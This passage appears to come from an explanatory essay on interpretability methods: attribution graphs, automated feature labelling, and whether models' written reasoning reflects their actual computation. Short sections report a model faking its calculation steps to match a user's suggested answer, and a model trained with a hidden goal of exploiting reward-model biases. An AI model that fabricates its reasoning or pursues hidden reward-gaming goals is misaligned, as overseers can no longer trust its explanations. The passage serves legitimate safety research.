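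To decide what to delete, the software estimates each node's influence on the output through every possible route. If A is the table of connection strengths, ignoring signs and scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct connections, A² covers routes with two connections, and so on. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to balance coverage against readability.

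The table shows the trade-off for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. The last column gives the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining features and tokens account for. The researchers call this share "completeness", using the word in another sense.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
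| 80% (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 70% | 27 | 58% |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three quarters of the reading, with a loss of 17 percentage points. But the pruned graph is a selected explanation, with factors chosen by the size of their influence. The same rule would drop region from the list of reasons for the refused loan. Someone checking a language model for a rare but dangerous behavior might likewise need one of the weak connections.

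The published diagrams leave out even more, because researchers omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen's team chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams account for.

Reading the graphs is slow. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Each graph explains a single token, so tracing every word of a 200-word answer would take at least 200 graphs, or between 200 and 400 hours of reading.

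The same researchers estimate that, even with this effort, the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes. The estimate is rough, with no stated test of what counts as insight, and it comes from the people who know the tool best, so a newcomer would presumably do worse.

Keeping more of the graph would not fix all of the failures, because some causes are missing from even the full version:

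- Graphs do not show why attention moved information where it did. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer to the text around option B, but not to whatever had identified 1945 as correct.
- Error nodes can hide the important steps. When someone asked for malware in scrambled text, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.
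- Graphs include only active features, although an inactive one can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and names it knows suppress them. To explain why it invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features stayed quiet.

An unpruned attribution graph is therefore too long to read and still falls short of a complete causal attribution.

### What researchers have learned from the graphs

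Despite these gaps, specialists have learned things from the graphs that the model's own text did not reveal. In one test, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its working as if it had calculated the cosine and got 0.8. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

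Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have gotten a false account. But the researchers chose the prompt with a clear guess about what they would find, so the example does not show that someone who suspected nothing would notice the problem from a graph.

The same caution applies to a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to satisfy the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The feature's constant activity surprised them, although they already knew about the goal.

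The researchers believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they neither recorded their predictions in advance nor made a blind comparison. They also warn that failing to find dangerous behaviour would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, since the method could easily have missed the relevant steps. For now, the graphs seem most useful to specialists who already have a suspicion to investigate, much like the heatmaps in the experiments on faulty image classifiers.

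### Software that labels and groups the features

Because labelling and grouping take so long, several teams have tried to automate them. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test each feature on a few new prompts that vary the subject but keep a similar form. One for the Dallas prompt was "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Fixed rules then sort the features by how they respond. A feature that always peaks on the word "Texas" goes into a Texas group, while one that peaks just before the word "capital" goes into a group of features that promote saying "capital". A researcher who doubts a label can look up which rule produced it.

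In Gemma-2-2B, the graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. Birardi and Paulo compared their result with a published human annotation of the same prompt.

| | Software | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 458 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Share of important inputs accounted for | 83% | 70% |
| Share of influence from prompt to answer that runs through the groups | 53% | 30% |
| Successful swaps | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

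The swaps tested whether the groups could control the answer. For each of the 49 other states, the researchers suppressed that state's features, amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". Random sets of features never produced that answer.

The human's 21 features worked almost as well as the much longer list, even though they covered far less of the graph. The comparison is only partial, since the software chose the suppressed features in both cases and the researchers counted the best of several versions of each swap. Still, it suggests that a short selection can be enough to steer a model. Being able to steer a model may not mean understanding it, since people in the hotel review experiment could push a model's output in the direction they wanted without being able to predict it. The software's groups were also less reliable on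 some other subjects. They redirected the answer in 78% of swaps for book authors, but in only 19% for painters' first names.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's neurons by which words in the prompt drive them and which outputs they promote. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. This is close to forward simulation with a language model as the participant. On questions about state capitals, descriptions by people and by the language model were about equally good for predicting which words drove a group (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). The language model's descriptions were better for predicting a group's effects on the output (0.81, against 0.65 for people's descriptions).

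The simplest approach may be to have a language model do all the labeling and grouping of features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five sample texts and the words it promotes, and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

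The method was tested on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. It found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it overlooked relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the labeled supernodes were real causes of the answer.

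The pipeline did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture steps that earlier research had identified. One likely reason is that GPT-5 mini, which sorted the features, was given only the prompt, the model's top predictions and the features' descriptions. It had no information about where the features were in the network or how they were connected.

People also struggle to label features for arithmetic. Ameisen's team could check their labels exactly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had made many mistakes when they relied on sample texts alone. For example, they labeled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it represented only adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can check every possible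 case.

Automated labelling may be more useful for choosing which graphs a person should examine. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting the graphs were, and examined the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River.

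### What a reader learns from a machine-written summary

None of these projects tested whether a person who reads a graph or its summary understands the model better. To judge their supernodes, Patel's team asked language models to pick, from ten candidates, the feature that belonged to a group. The models succeeded 81% of the time with the automatic groups closest in size to the human ones and 67% with the human groups, compared with 10% for guessing. With sample texts instead of features, they did equally well on both kinds of group. The labels are therefore distinctive enough for software to match them with their contents. But a language model stood in for the reader, as in the simulated audit with one to five features, and people may not use the labels in the same way.

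An accurate summary can also mislead. Someone told only that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin will not know about the direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and may think the answer depends entirely on the middle step. When a language model writes the summary, readers have to go back to the graph to see what it left out or merged, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

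Researchers could test readers with little extra work, because their experiments on features already provide questions with known answers. One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum while others work out its last digit. Researchers could show people this graph and ask what the model will answer if someone suppresses the features for the final 6. Ameisen and colleagues found that the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size but added 9 to itself, which makes 18, to get the last digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 if someone suppresses the features for the final 9, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. A reader who understood everything in the graph would have got one question right and one wrong. Comparing people who see the pruned graph, a short summary or nothing would show how much the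 graph and the summary each help.

### How strongly parts influence each other and what they compute

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attribution graph would be incomplete even if it had every node and all its labels were correct. The graph records how strongly one part of a model influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

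Suppose the Texas features and the capital features each add 3 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin", for a total of 6. Features in Anthropic's substitute network stay at zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2, either group is enough to activate the "Austin" feature, as in the capped sum. If it is 5, both are required, as in the product. The graph shows two connections of strength 3 in both cases, so a reader who wants to know what would happen without the Texas features also needs the threshold.

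Bushnaq and colleagues add that attributions based on gradients can misstate the strength of an influence. An attention component can be saturated, like the capped sum, and the gradient then underestimates the effect of removing an earlier part of the model. The researchers apply these criticisms to their own work, in which they broke a small language model's parameters into simpler pieces and drew attribution graphs of how the pieces interact. They still consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows. That seems right, since a graph can show that Texas was involved in the answer about Dallas, though it isn't enough to predict how the model will handle a new prompt.

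Generalising from one graph to another is also difficult because each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The features also tend to be very specific. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Someone who had studied what caused "during" in one sentence might find none of the same features in the next.

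The choice of features can change what the computation appears to be. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of digits, so a person who had seen only the graphs would think that the model had memorised a table of sums. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the substitute network breaks up the geometric pattern.

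### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many newer models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. People can read it without knowing about features or graphs, so it might seem an easier way to learn what caused an answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could tell which sentences in the reasoning led to later ones.

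The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple maths problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted sentence counted as a cause. The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to a highlighted sentence and had to choose the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, that had caused it. A hint showed how the highlighted sentence would have begun without the correct one.

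Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Experience with AI, a scientific background and more time on a question made no significant difference. Even when at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, which happened on half of the questions, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

The definition of a cause may partly explain the low score. In one of the paper's examples, a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the highlighted sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that repeats the distance from the problem is an obvious choice. Deleting that earlier sentence probably changes nothing because the model can still read the distance in the problem. A participant who chose it would have correctly identified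 where the information appears, but not the effect of removing the sentence. As with Alice's rejection, changing one fact at a time overlooks a cause that has a backup.

The results for the two models fit this explanation. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have followed a plausible story about how the sentences connect, which for Qwen-3 led them away from the right answer. Whatever the reason, they could not tell from the text which steps the model's next sentence depended on. Levy and colleagues gave everyone the full text, so their experiment does not show whether a shorter version, or one with the dependencies marked, would have helped.

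Written reasoning can also include steps that the answer does not depend on. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, studied this with puzzles in which a model looks up a chain of made-up facts and states each step. They replaced the model's internal activity at one stated step with its activity from a version of the puzzle where that step had a different result. If the final answer changed to match, the answer depended on that step. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, this happened for 77% of the steps. Editing the written step instead changed the answer 88% of the time, so tests that only edit the text may overstate how much a model relies on what it wrote.

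In an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of stated steps that affected the answer fell from 68% in two-step puzzles to 30% in six-step ones. Its longest explanations therefore contained the most steps that made no difference.
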